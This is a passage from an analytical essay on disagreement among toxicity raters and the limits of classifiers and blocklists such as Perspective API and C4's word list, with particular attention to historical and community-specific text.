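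Outsiders could still miss grief when the sign of it was unfamiliar. In an interview, one expert explained that a post was labelled as loss partly because its photograph showed a handmade card of a kind that people make in prison and send home. The experts also immediately recognised several faces in a drawing as local rappers who had all died by violence, which an outsider would not have known.

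Hand gestures mattered most for aggression. "Throwing up" a gang's sign shows that a person belongs to the gang, while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect for it. Hand gestures appeared in 572 of the images, and the students and experts disagreed about aggression in 42% of those tweets. The students agreed with each other because a gesture made neither of them more likely to choose the aggression label. Patton and colleagues observe that hiring more non-experts would probably not have revealed the importance of gestures.

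The students applied some labels less often than the experts, but they were more likely to mark a post as substance use when a joint was visible. About 95% of the conflicting labels that marked such posts as substance use came from the students. Some readers also did not recognise "asl" as a phonetic spelling of "as hell", and the two students gave conflicting substance-use labels to more than half of the seven tweets that contained it.

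### Knowledge or caution

The prison card and the spelling are clear examples of missing knowledge, but the large gap on aggression is harder to explain. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have labelled more posts as aggressive to keep their community safe, because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew. The students may have labelled fewer for fear of reinforcing a stereotype of young Black people as violent.

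Raters who understand a post equally well could still label it differently if they weigh the two possible errors differently. Let *p* be a rater's estimate of the chance that the post threatens someone, *M* the harm of missing a real threat, and *F* the harm of wrongly labelling a harmless post. Labelling the post does less expected harm than not labelling it when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). An expert who thinks a missed threat is nine times as bad as a false accusation should label anything above a 10% chance. A student who thinks a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed threat should label only what is above a 75% chance. If both think there is a 30% chance that a particular photograph contains a threat, the expert will label it and the student will not.

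Patton and colleagues cite real cases of harm from both misread posts and missed threats. In New York, more than 100 young Black men were arrested after investigators misread gestures on Facebook, though some of them had no part in the crime being investigated. In Charleston, Dylann Roof, a white man whose threats on social media police had missed, killed nine African American churchgoers.

The instructions differed too. The students followed a set procedure, while the experts received no definition of aggression because the researchers wanted to learn how the community would define it. A student who knew what a downward sign meant might still have called it disrespectful rather than aggressive. The interviews give some insight into the experts' reasons, but they covered only 60 tweets, about a tenth of the disagreements.

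### What beliefs and identity contribute

Some differences between raters have little to do with what they know. The computer scientist Maarten Sap warned in a news report from the University of Washington's Allen School (2019) that judgements of toxicity depend on dialect and on who is speaking to whom. In a 2022 study, Sap and others found that raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Teaching these raters history might not make them more likely to call anti-Black language toxic, because a reader can understand a plain insult and approve of it.

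Goyal and others, also in 2022, gave the same comments to three groups of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people and people who were neither. The groups labelled comments about those identities differently. The difference may come from knowledge, since a gay rater has probably heard insults that a straight rater has not, but it may equally come from how much an insult hurts the rater.

In *Whose Judgments Count?*, the sociologists Zhaodi Chen and Byungkyu Lee (2026) analysed a much larger set of judgements, from 16,221 Americans recruited through the labour platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Chen and Lee compared different people's answers to the same comment, so differences between groups could not arise because one group had read nastier material. They also allowed for age, education and political affiliation.

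The probability that a respondent wanted a comment removed was 33% for women and 30% for men. It was 39% for Asian respondents, 35% for Black respondents and 33% for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for white respondents. For lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents it was 33%, compared with 31% for everyone else.

These differences are modest. The raters also judged how toxic each comment was. Women and Asian respondents rated the comments no more toxic than men and white respondents did, but wanted more of them removed. Chen and Lee suggest that people may agree that a comment is harmful but differ in their sympathy for its target and for the person who would be censored.

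The researchers then simulated the effect of changing who decides which comments to remove. Each simulation drew a team of 20 respondents. For each comment that anyone on the team had rated, one of those raters, chosen at random, decided whether to remove it. The researchers then measured the percentage reduction in the toxicity perceived by a given group. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity perceived by women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

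A team that mirrored the American population did not protect every group equally. Black users still had the smallest reduction of the four racial groups, and lesbian, gay and bisexual users had a smaller one than other people. When a majority of five decided each comment, Black respondents remained less protected than white respondents until they made up about 60% of the pool. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents needed to make up about 70%. For this version, Chen and Lee had to estimate how people would have judged comments they had not rated.

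The simulation has no separate penalty for removing a harmless post, which is a serious omission for accounts of racism. On average, Black respondents wanted more comments removed than white respondents did, yet the neighbourhood study found that people and algorithms removed too many posts in which the writers described racism against themselves. A platform that removed more posts overall would probably satisfy these respondents' wish for more removals but also take down more of their accounts of racism, so moderators also need to distinguish insults from reports of them.

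### Telling the causes apart

Some disagreement between raters is only carelessness, but a single yes-or-no label doesn't show why they disagree. Checking whether each person answers consistently can help detect carelessness. The Stanford Daily's *‘People will always disagree’* reports that Stanford researchers looked for each rater's most consistent response to the same type of comment and used these "primary labels" to filter out misinterpretation and contradiction. The remaining disagreement better reflects people's settled views, though a rater who has never learned what a gesture means can misread it consistently.

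This disagreement among raters is large enough to change how good a classifier appears. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) describes a classifier whose score fell from 0.95, where 1 is perfect, to at most 0.73 once the researchers accounted for it. Studying such disagreement requires knowing who gave which label. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) discusses publishing this information, which is lost when a dataset contains only the majority answer.

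Researchers could test whether ignorance is the cause by supplying the missing fact and asking again. Suppose students label 10% of photographs showing a downward gang sign as aggressive, and community experts label 50%. Both groups then read a short note on what the sign means and label a similar set. This time the students label 35% as aggressive and the experts 55%.

The experts already knew the meaning, so their 5-point rise measures how far reading the note shifts people towards the label without teaching them anything. Subtracting those 5 points from the students' 25-point rise leaves 20 points as an estimate of the effect of knowledge, which is half of the original 40-point gap. All these numbers are invented, and a real study would also need a control group that read an irrelevant note, in case people label differently the second time anyway.

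The other half of the gap could come from values or from experience that does not fit into a note. To tell these apart, raters could first say what the gesture means, then estimate the chance that the post threatens someone, and finally decide whether to label it. If students and experts gave similar estimates but different labels, they would be weighing the harms differently. If their estimates differed even when everyone had correctly identified the gesture's meaning, the experts might be drawing on years of seeing which quarrels led to violence. These questions would not fully separate values from experience, since losing a friend may make an expert fear a missed threat more.

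The same design would suit a neighbour's account of racism. A rater who thinks the writer is insulting white people has misread the post, and an explanation or a better guideline may help. But if a rater can correctly describe what happened and still wants the post removed, the disagreement is about what belongs on the platform, and a history lesson is unlikely to settle it.

### What it costs to ask the community

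Community members know things that training fails to teach, but there are usually few of them. With only two community experts, Patton and colleagues could not take a majority vote. The experts disagreed about aggression on 13.4% of all tweets, and on 29% of those that showed a hand gesture. The share of tweets counted as aggressive was therefore 10.1% if both experts had to apply the label and 23.6% if one was enough.

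One expert labelled 20.3% of the tweets as aggression and 11.8% as loss, while the other labelled 13.4% as aggression and 18.6% as loss. Perhaps one of them read a threat of revenge in some posts where the other read mourning. A post about a murdered friend could easily contain both. We can't tell from these figures whether the experts disagreed about the same tweets. Still, the difference makes it unwise to treat one local person's judgment as the whole neighbourhood's, and the young people who wrote the posts might have disagreed with both experts.

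Expertise did not prevent accidental mistakes either. The experts took 48 hours on average to label the whole set, and in the interviews they admitted sometimes choosing the wrong label by accident. Slower work would probably have reduced these mistakes, but it would also have cost more. The researchers hired the experts and paid them by the hour for their interviews, which was better compensation than the chance to win a mug that the Dutch scholars received.

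Labeling may also cause pain that pay does not make up for. A community expert who labels a drawing of dead rappers may have known the people in it, who are strangers to a student. Patton and colleagues did not measure distress. *I'm not this Person*, a study of racism and content moderators, argues that scholars have focused more on racist users and platform policies than on what shapes the moderators' own experience.

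*HateBuffer* (Park, 2025) explores protecting moderators by modifying hateful text before they see it. This could help with direct abuse. It is riskier for an account of racism or a historical document, because the rater may need the exact wording to tell whether the text uses hateful language or only mentions it.

Local knowledge also creates a privacy risk, because someone who can recognise what strangers would miss, as the experts did with the prison card and the drawn faces, may also recognise whoever wrote the post. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018), which used a similar set of Chicago posts, ruled out crowd workers because they lacked local knowledge and because of the risk to users' privacy. Employing a few trusted people means fewer people see the posts, but those few must do all the work.

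In that paper, two students and two community experts labelled each tweet, another rater broke ties between the students, and experts living in the neighbourhoods reviewed the final labels. An expert's correction could then improve the students' later work, which is more useful than one additional vote.

Experts could save more time if they read only the posts that outsiders were likely to get wrong. Patton and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict where students and experts would disagree. After training on just 50 tweets, it reached an F1 score of about 0.55, compared with about 0.25 for a baseline that used only the overall rate of disagreement. (F1 is high when a model finds most of the disagreements and raises few false alarms.) The best version relied on image features, such as guns and hand gestures, that people had to label first. A version that used only words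 needed more than 200 tweets to beat the baseline and never beat it by much, so the method would need considerable improvement to pick out the difficult passages in a text without pictures.

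## How much surrounding text changes a rater's judgement

Showing raters more of the surrounding text costs less than hiring people who know the subject. It may be enough when a passage is confusing only because the rest of the exchange is missing. "Great argument!" reads as friendly on its own but as sarcastic after a comment that calls someone stupid.

That example comes from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where editors argue about articles. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) used these pages in *Toxicity Detection* to measure how often the preceding comment changes a toxicity label.

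### Wikipedia comments with and without the preceding one

The researchers drew 250 comments at random and gave them to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the comment before it and the title of the discussion. Three people in each group judged each comment, and the majority decided the label. The workers found 11 comments toxic without context and 16 with it.

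That net rise of five came from 13 changed labels, or 5.2% of the total. Nine comments went from harmless to toxic and four from toxic to harmless. One of the four contained the words "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" The previous comment had discussed how people might interpret a flame on a gay pride emblem, so the writer was asking about a possible offensive reading of the emblem.

The 5.2% rate is low largely because both groups judged nearly all the comments harmless. Of the 20 comments that at least one group called toxic, the two agreed on only seven. Some labels would probably have changed even without added context, because three new raters may disagree with the first three. The study had no second group without context to measure how often that happens. It also assumed that labels given with context were more reliable.

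Thirteen changes are too few to establish a direction. If increases and decreases were equally likely, at least nine of the 13 would be increases about 13% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from another 20,000 comments, half labelled with context and half without. Raters labelled 1.5% toxic with context and 0.6% without. The two halves contained different comments, so we can't count how many labels context changed.

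Pavlopoulos and colleagues then tested whether classifiers improved when they also received the preceding comment. They measured how often a classifier scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. Perspective reached 79.3% on the comment alone and 81.9% with the preceding comment added, but the difference was not statistically significant. BERT, a language model further trained for this task, scored between 73% and 76% with or without context. The researchers suggest that the classifiers were trained on too few comments whose labels depended on context to learn how to use it.

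### When context makes a text look milder

On Twitter, context had the opposite effect. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets along with the tweets that preceded them. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the same tweets without the preceding ones. Workers labelled 18% of the tweets abusive without context and 10% with it, so at least 672 labels changed.

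One tweet called "those damn victims" the worst. The tweet before it reported a Penn State University trustee's remark about how much sympathy he had left for the victims of Jerry Sandusky, a football coach who sexually abused boys. Together, the tweets show that the writer of the later one was mocking the trustee, but neither explains who Sandusky was.

When shown context, workers labelled 12% of tweets abusive if there was one earlier tweet and 6% if there were more than five. Part of that difference isn't due to context, since workers also labelled fewer tweets from long threads abusive when they saw them alone (14%, against 20% for the shortest threads). Context reduced abusive labels by 42% in the shortest threads and 56% in the longest, so additional tweets may have helped somewhat.

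Swearing explains much of the change. The correlation between profanity and the abusive label was 0.77 when raters saw tweets alone and 0.39 when they saw them with context, probably because raters could often see from the thread that friends were joking. On Wikipedia, raters had flagged few comments without context, so adding it could clear only a few.

*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) studied 10,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform. Ten people had already labelled each comment without context, and five new raters labelled it after seeing the preceding comment. The yes-or-no label changed for 5.3% of comments. The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24% of comments and rose for 10%. Xenos and colleagues describe this as consistent with the Wikipedia study, but context increased the number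 of toxic labels in that study. Many of the small shifts are probably noise, because five raters cannot reproduce a share such as one in ten.

In another sample, a comment joked that Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau should also apologise for ruining the economy. The next comment asked what this had to do with "the rape and abuse of boys and girls in residential schools". These were boarding schools for Indigenous children, many of whom the authorities had taken from their families. When the question was shown alone, 30% of raters found it toxic, compared with 60% when it was shown with the preceding comment.

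The increase may be due to chance, since it compares three raters out of ten in one group with three out of five in the other. The raters, most often from the United States, may also have noticed the rebuke without knowing what the apology was for. The preceding comment mentions it but doesn't explain it.

### What selective context would save

Since context leaves most labels unchanged, a platform could show it only where it is likely to matter. Xenos and colleagues trained a version of BERT to predict, from the comment alone, how much the share of toxic labels would rise or fall with context. This is feasible because some comments, such as "NO!!", obviously depend on what came before.

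The researchers used this estimator to pick the 250 comments, out of about two million, whose labels were most likely to change with context, and compared them with 250 random ones. They counted context as mattering when the share of toxic labels moved by more than the combined standard error of the two groups of raters, a looser test than a changed yes-or-no label. By this test, context mattered for 39.6% of the estimator's picks and 17.2% of the random comments.

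At the Wikipedia rate of 5.2%, the labels of 5,200 out of 100,000 comments would change, 3,600 to toxic and 1,600 to harmless. Because the sample had only 250 comments, the true total could plausibly be between about 3,000 and 9,000. The Civil Comments rate gives almost the same estimate, 5,300.

Context also takes time to read. The Civil Comments posts averaged 56.5 words and the posts before them 68.8, so adding the preceding post to every comment more than doubles the reading. The table applies these lengths to the 100,000 comments, on the assumption that the estimator keeps its 2.3-fold advantage and finds changed labels just as well.

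| Comments shown with the preceding one | Words in one reading of the batch | Label changes missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 million | 5,200 |
| 10,000 chosen by the estimator | 6.3 million | about 4,000 |
| 30,000 chosen by the estimator | 7.7 million | about 1,600 |
| 5,200 chosen perfectly | 6.0 million | 0 |
| All 100,000 | 12.5 million | 0 |

Perfect selection would save each rater 94,800 readings of a preceding comment and cut the total reading by about half. The estimator's rows are optimistic because the 250 comments it selected were the top 0.0125% of those available, equivalent to about a dozen in a batch of 100,000. Its advantage would probably shrink further down the list.

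The estimator also helps little with the skull paragraph, because it was trained to find comments that depend on the previous one, and a neighbouring comment is unlikely to explain race science.

### Text, source and knowledge

People use "context" to mean the neighbouring text, facts about the speaker and the place of publication, or knowledge of the events. The experiments on Wikipedia, Twitter and Civil Comments varied only the neighbouring text, and the five-sentence passages in the Dutch newspaper study supplied no other kind of context. Xenos and colleagues show why the speaker and place matter with the example of a play about a murder, in which an actor may say things on stage that would be illegal elsewhere.

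This invented passage from a memoir shows why a longer excerpt may not be enough.

> When the Youth League came to clean the island, my aunt said the reds had brought it on themselves. She said it at the well, loudly, while the policeman's wife was filling her jar. That night she burned my uncle's letters. In spring we planted barley as usual, and nobody mentioned the upper village.

A rater who sees only "the reds had brought it on themselves" will probably take it for the writer's view. The full sentence attributes the words to the aunt, and the next two suggest that she wanted the policeman's wife to hear them. The longer excerpt corrects this misreading, but it still does not mention that anybody died.

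The passage is about Jeju, a South Korean island where soldiers, police and an anti-communist group called the Northwest Youth League killed thousands of villagers in 1948 and 1949. They accused many of the victims of supporting communist rebels. A reader who knows this can see that "clean" means kill, that the aunt spoke to protect her family, and that nobody mentioned the upper village because its people were dead. Ten more pages of surrounding text might not explain any of this, because a survivor writing for other islanders doesn't need to.

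Knowing the source would help in another way. If a rater knew that the passage came from a museum's collection of testimony, they would be less likely to suspect the writer of approving of the killings. If the aunt's remark had appeared in a League leaflet of 1948, it would have been a justification of them. But a rater could know the source and still not know what happened on Jeju.

### Background notes for raters

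In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) gave 16 Korean comments in English translation to two graduate students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany. One comment compared a country's rulers to the same Youth League. Both students answered "I don't know" and asked for information about the League.

The students marked another comment, which called for rooting out "pro-Japanese collaborators", as offensive because of "root out". Most Korean raters labelled it harmless, since "pro-Japanese collaborators" refers to people who cooperated with Japanese colonial rule. Park and colleagues treat that label as correct, though a well-informed reader might still find the wording aggressive.

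The researchers had the language model GPT-4o supply such knowledge by picking out unfamiliar references, searching the web and writing a short explanation without judging the comment. Three outsiders labelled 12 comments, then labelled them again with these notes. Their accuracy rose from 22% to 61% (from 8 to 22 correct answers out of 36). GPT-4o's own accuracy rose from 67% to 92%. These gains are large, but the set was tiny, and the outsiders may have improved partly because they had already thought about the comments.

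A larger test used 171 comments. Three copies of GPT-4o read each comment with a note, and three outsiders decided the 28 cases on which the copies disagreed. Accuracy was 78%, compared with 71% for GPT-4o without notes. But for the 61 comments that mainly required factual knowledge of Korea, accuracy was 75% with this system and 78% without it. The difference is only about two comments, so the notes may not have reduced accuracy, but they didn't improve it where one would most expect them to. All three copies agreed on the wrong answer for 31 comments, so no person reviewed those.

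*Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) tests language models on veiled attacks. It gives the example of a call for America to return to how things were in the South "before". A reader needs to know about slavery and the Jim Crow segregation laws to recognise what the writer wants back. When one model classifies a text with low confidence, the paper's system gets input from a second model, which has received Wikipedia material about the group concerned.

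The researchers tested this on short, machine-written statements about six groups. Without the second model, the system caught 35% of hateful statements on average and cleared every harmless one. With it, the system caught 75% of hateful statements and cleared 96.9% of harmless ones. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless statements about Black people. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the Wikipedia material, because a second model without that material might also have helped.

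Background text can also make a classifier perform worse. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) had a language model write background notes for tweets and gave a classifier each tweet with its note. The classifier's F1 score rose from 0.72 to 0.75. When they instead added the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles about names in the tweet, the score fell to 0.70.

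Even with the better notes, the classifier wrongly flagged 187 harmless tweets (4.4% of the test set) that it had passed without them. One tweet warned people against becoming a "groyper", a member of an American far-right movement. The classifier flagged it when given a note that associated groypers with hateful ideologies. A note on race science could cause the same error with the skull paragraph by adding more words about racism to a text that already contains many.

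A note may also be wrong. Brook and Markov describe a meme that shows the comedian Bill Cosby and refers to drugging women. The language model mistook the people in it for sitcom characters and described the joke as a warning about overindulgence. Given this note, the classifier failed to flag the meme, which it had recognised as misogynous without the note.

Explanations from the community concerned are less likely to contain such mistakes. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 132 examples of insensitive speech from 22 Hindu and Chakma people in Bangladesh, who explained what was wrong with each one. Das and colleagues report that GPT-4's feedback on a text was more accurate about the cultural background when it could look up these explanations. But they tested it on examples from the same collection, so GPT-4 could look up the explanation of the text it was judging.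 The test also could not show whether the explanations prevented false positives, because people had chosen every example for being insensitive.

### Historical writing remains untested

These experiments used online comments, tweets, memes and short machine-written statements, not historical documents. They do not establish how often a longer excerpt would change the label on a memoir or a colonial report, or whether a background note would prevent more false positives than it caused. The language models in the note experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may need fewer notes because they have more historical knowledge.

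Researchers could adapt the test suggested for the Chicago gang signs. They would give different raters a short or a long excerpt of each passage, with or without a note on the events, and compare their labels with those of historians. The passages should include real propaganda, to check that raters still flag it.

The researchers would also need to check that raters had read the extra text. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried showing crowd workers all the earlier comments in a discussion, the workers tended to ignore them. In the final study, they showed only one earlier comment and asked workers whether it was more or less toxic than the one they were judging, so that the workers had to read it.

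## Wikipedia comments, Perspective API and the scoring of encyclopaedic text

Pavlopoulos and colleagues used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which were also the source of early training data for Perspective API, the most widely used toxicity classifier. Researchers have since run Perspective on web pages and language model output, which differ greatly from an argument between two editors.

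### Who labelled the comments

Wulczyn and colleagues had crowd workers label 115,737 comments for personal attacks. In a random sample of 37,611, only 0.9% were attacks according to most of the raters who labelled them. That is too few to train a classifier well, so the researchers added 78,126 comments written by users around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others. Of these, 16.9% were attacks.

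The researchers took comments from the discussion pages of articles and users, not from the articles themselves. The data could therefore include a quarrel about the article on slavery, but not the article itself.

Several crowd workers also marked each comment as toxic or healthy. The published dataset, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, contains more than 100,000 comments. According to *Analyzing Uncivil Speech Provocation and Implicit Topics in Online Political News* (2018), which reused the data, the question was whether the comment made a healthy or a toxic contribution, and whether it made the rater want to leave the discussion or continue it. The second part makes little sense for an encyclopaedia article, which has no discussion to leave.

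The dataset includes details about the workers, such as gender, age, education and first language, but not whether they had heard of race science. Rob repeats a critic's observation that the workers were 65% men and skewed towards non-native speakers of English. *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017) compared the sexes and found that women agreed with each other slightly less than men did (an alpha of 0.468 against 0.494) and rated comments slightly less toxic. Classifiers trained on either group's labels made more false positives when the researchers tested them against women's judgements than against men's.

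In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) describe how Jigsaw turned such labels into Perspective. The project grew out of a meeting with women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign around video games. Crowd workers rated a private collection of messages, including Wikipedia comments, on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". They had eight examples to guide them and did not see the surrounding conversation. The New York Times also shared 16 million comments, along with its moderators' decisions on them, which Jigsaw used to train a second set of models.

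Perspective eventually covered 18 languages and was trained on 38 million records. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw never documented who its raters were, where all the text came from or how the labelling worked. This makes known faults hard to explain. For example, Perspective gives German text higher scores than comparable text in other languages, but outsiders cannot tell whether the raters, the instructions or the choice of text caused the difference.

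### What Perspective sees of a paragraph

Perspective's raters could label a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away, although the published definition requires both. The instructions quoted by Rieder and Skop also weakened the second condition to "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion".

Perspective also scores every text alone, without information about the writer, the audience or the place of publication. A claim that Africans have inferior minds gets the same score in a racist post as in a museum label that reproduces it. The problem gets worse if a developer splits an article into sentences before scoring them, because a phrase such as "on this view" is then separated from the text that identifies whose view it is.

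Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit that its documentation did not mention. The skull paragraph has just under 600 characters, and the cut comes right after "Later anthropologists abandoned the ranking", so the scored text would include the rejection but not the reasons for it. One more sentence about the anatomists would have pushed the rejection past the limit too. Writers often describe a discredited theory before they explain what was wrong with it, so a limit like this can leave the theory to be scored without the criticism.

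The Perspective score predicts readers' reactions and does not measure harm. It is also not a reliable probability, because Jigsaw calibrated the scores on a test set in which half the texts were toxic, a proportion found in almost no real collection.

Assume, generously, that the scores are exact probabilities for that evenly split set. In a collection where a share *π* of the texts is toxic, a text with score *s* is then toxic with probability *sπ*/(*sπ* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *π*)). If 1% of the texts are toxic, a score of 0.7, which many studies used as their threshold, corresponds to a probability of 2.3%, a score of 0.9 to 8.3%, and a score of 0.99 to 50%.

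### Why naming a group raised the score

Early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to the training data, where the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, then 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%, of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A classifier that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would have been right about most of those comments. The raters may have labelled all of them correctly. The classifier went wrong because its training data contained too few non-toxic uses of the word.

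The same fault could affect encyclopaedic sentences. An early version of the classifier gave a score of 0.46 to "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam", which could open an encyclopaedia article.

Dixon and colleagues corrected the imbalance by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences that differed only in the group they named. They measured the gap between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The total fell from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding the same number of random article passages did not help (77.7), so the improvement came from choosing passages that contained the affected words. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) later compared Perspective's first version with its sixth and found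 that the bias had shrunk but not disappeared.

This method corrects only for the words on the developers' list. The terms Dixon and colleagues charted include "African", "Jewish" and "black", but not "Negro" or other group names that now appear mostly in historical writing. A classifier could score sentences about Africans fairly and still give the skull paragraph a high score.

Raising the threshold would reduce these false positives, but Perspective already misses many attacks that avoid crude language. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) tested Perspective on antisemitic posts and, according to Hartmann and colleagues, showed that it recognises antisemitism only at a very basic level.

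### Comment sections, training text and benchmarks

Perspective was free and easy to use, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. The New York Times and Vox Media used it in their comment systems. Some sites warned people before they posted, and others used the scores to sort comments for human moderators. Jigsaw advised against fully automatic moderation because its models would always make some mistakes. A moderator who sees a high score on a comment about slavery can still read and publish it.

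Researchers often used the scores without such a check. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen were critiques, and the team sorted the other 223 by how each used the classifier. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of scoring a harmless historical text too high.

| Use | Papers | Effect of a wrongly high score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for other classifiers | 83 | Counts as an error, if the reference label is right |
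| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 | Makes a discussion of history look hostile |
| Filtering training text for language models | 29 | Removes the text before a model can learn from it |
| Evaluating language models | 61 | Lowers a model's result for an accurate answer |

Google and DeepMind have both reported filtering training text with Perspective, according to Hartmann and colleagues. A person can appeal when a post is removed, but a web page's author will probably never learn that a filter dropped the page from a training set. If researchers also use Perspective to evaluate the trained model, they are unlikely to notice the loss, because a model that says little about slavery will probably get a low toxicity score, which counts as a good result.

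Wikipedia's articles also supply prompts for these evaluations. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark (HELM), includes a test called BOLD, which gives a model the first few words of a Wikipedia sentence and scores the toxicity of what it writes next. The sentences concern professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) puts the number of openings at 23,679. HELM treats the openings as harmless, so any toxicity must come from the continuation. But if an opening is about a political movement that carried out massacres, a model that continues with an accurate account of them may get a worse score than one that writes something vague.

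Perspective's scores also changed without notice, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a way to stay on an older version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored an unchanged benchmark of about 100,000 text openings with a later version, about 10,000 openings went from toxic to harmless and 232 went the other way. The ranking of 37 language models in HELM's toxicity test also changed.

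Developers have trained other classifiers on the same labels. Jigsaw released Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity and for subtypes such as threats and insults, and the machine-learning library TensorFlow distributes them as a ready-made dataset. Detoxify, the most used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. According to its documentation, it tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. It will therefore have trouble scoring any history that quotes abuse.

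### The word list behind C4

Some filters use neither raters nor a trained classifier. C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) is a large collection of web text for training language models. Its creators removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words.

The list came from the picture library Shutterstock. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* explains that the company used it to filter search suggestions and recommendations. The test for including a word was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and the company acknowledged that the answer was subjective. A picture library has good reason not to suggest "swastika" to someone who has typed "sw". But C4's creators applied the same list to whole documents, so one word in a footnote could get a page removed.

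Several entries would remove ordinary historical pages:

- "Swastika" removes an account of Nazi Germany's flag, and also one of the symbol's much older use in Hinduism and Buddhism.
- "Wetback" removes pages that name Operation Wetback, the United States government's own name for its 1954 campaign to deport Mexicans.
- "White power" removes a history of American neo-Nazism that quotes the slogan.
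- "Strappado" removes descriptions of a torture in which the victim hangs by the wrists, tied behind the back. Niccolò Machiavelli suffered it in 1513.
- "Sodomy" removes histories of the laws against sex between men.

These examples follow from the rule, but nobody seems to have counted how many historical pages C4 lost. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined 100,000 of the excluded documents, using a program to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics.

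The researchers also read 50 excluded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list removed 42% of the documents that a language model classed as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English, so it may have removed first-hand accounts of Black life more often than outsiders' descriptions of it. The researchers advised against using blocklists to build such collections. Wikipedia is one of the best-represented sites in C4, so the list also determined which encyclopaedia articles a model could learn from there.

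A blocklist also misses hatred that contains no listed word. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched C4 for toxic documents by two methods. A word list flagged 0.01% of documents, as expected, since C4 had already been through a word filter. A classifier trained on Wikipedia and Twitter examples flagged 5.75%.

Some of that difference may be false positives, because the researchers counted a whole document as toxic if the classifier flagged any one sentence. If *f* is the chance of wrongly flagging a sentence and the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless document of *n* sentences is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* = 0.34%, the rate at which Wulczyn and colleagues' classifier flagged harmless comments, that chance is 7% for a page of 20 sentences and 29% for an article of 100. Length alone therefore makes a long encyclopaedia article more likely to be wrongly flagged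 than a short post.

### How many flags would be wrong

Suppose a developer runs a classifier over 100,000 paragraphs, of which 1% are hateful. It flags 90% of the hateful paragraphs and 5% of the harmless ones. It classifies about 95% of all the paragraphs correctly, but it flags 900 hateful paragraphs and 4,950 harmless ones, so only 15% of its flags are right. Harmless paragraphs outnumber hateful ones 99 to one, so a 5% error rate among them is enough to produce most of the flags.

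The table compares this example with others. Its third row uses the results that Wulczyn and colleagues measured on Wikipedia comments, and the other rows are invented.

| Hateful or attacking | Share of these caught | Share of harmless texts flagged | Right flags per 100,000 | Wrong flags per 100,000 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
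| 0.9% | 63% | 0.34% | 567 | 337 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

The measured classifier did much better on harmless comments than the invented classifiers did, but it was tested on the kind of text it was trained on. Hateful paragraphs are presumably far rarer in published encyclopaedia articles than attacks are in editors' arguments, so the last row may be the more realistic warning for articles, though its 5% error rate is only an assumption.

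As with raters, an average can hide where a classifier's errors fall. Suppose that 2,000 of the 99,000 harmless paragraphs describe slavery, genocide or race science, and that a classifier used as a filter removes 40% of those and 0.34% of the other 97,000. It makes 800 mistakes on the historical paragraphs and about 330 on the rest. The overall false positive rate is 1.1%, which a developer might well accept.

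### Comments, articles and edits

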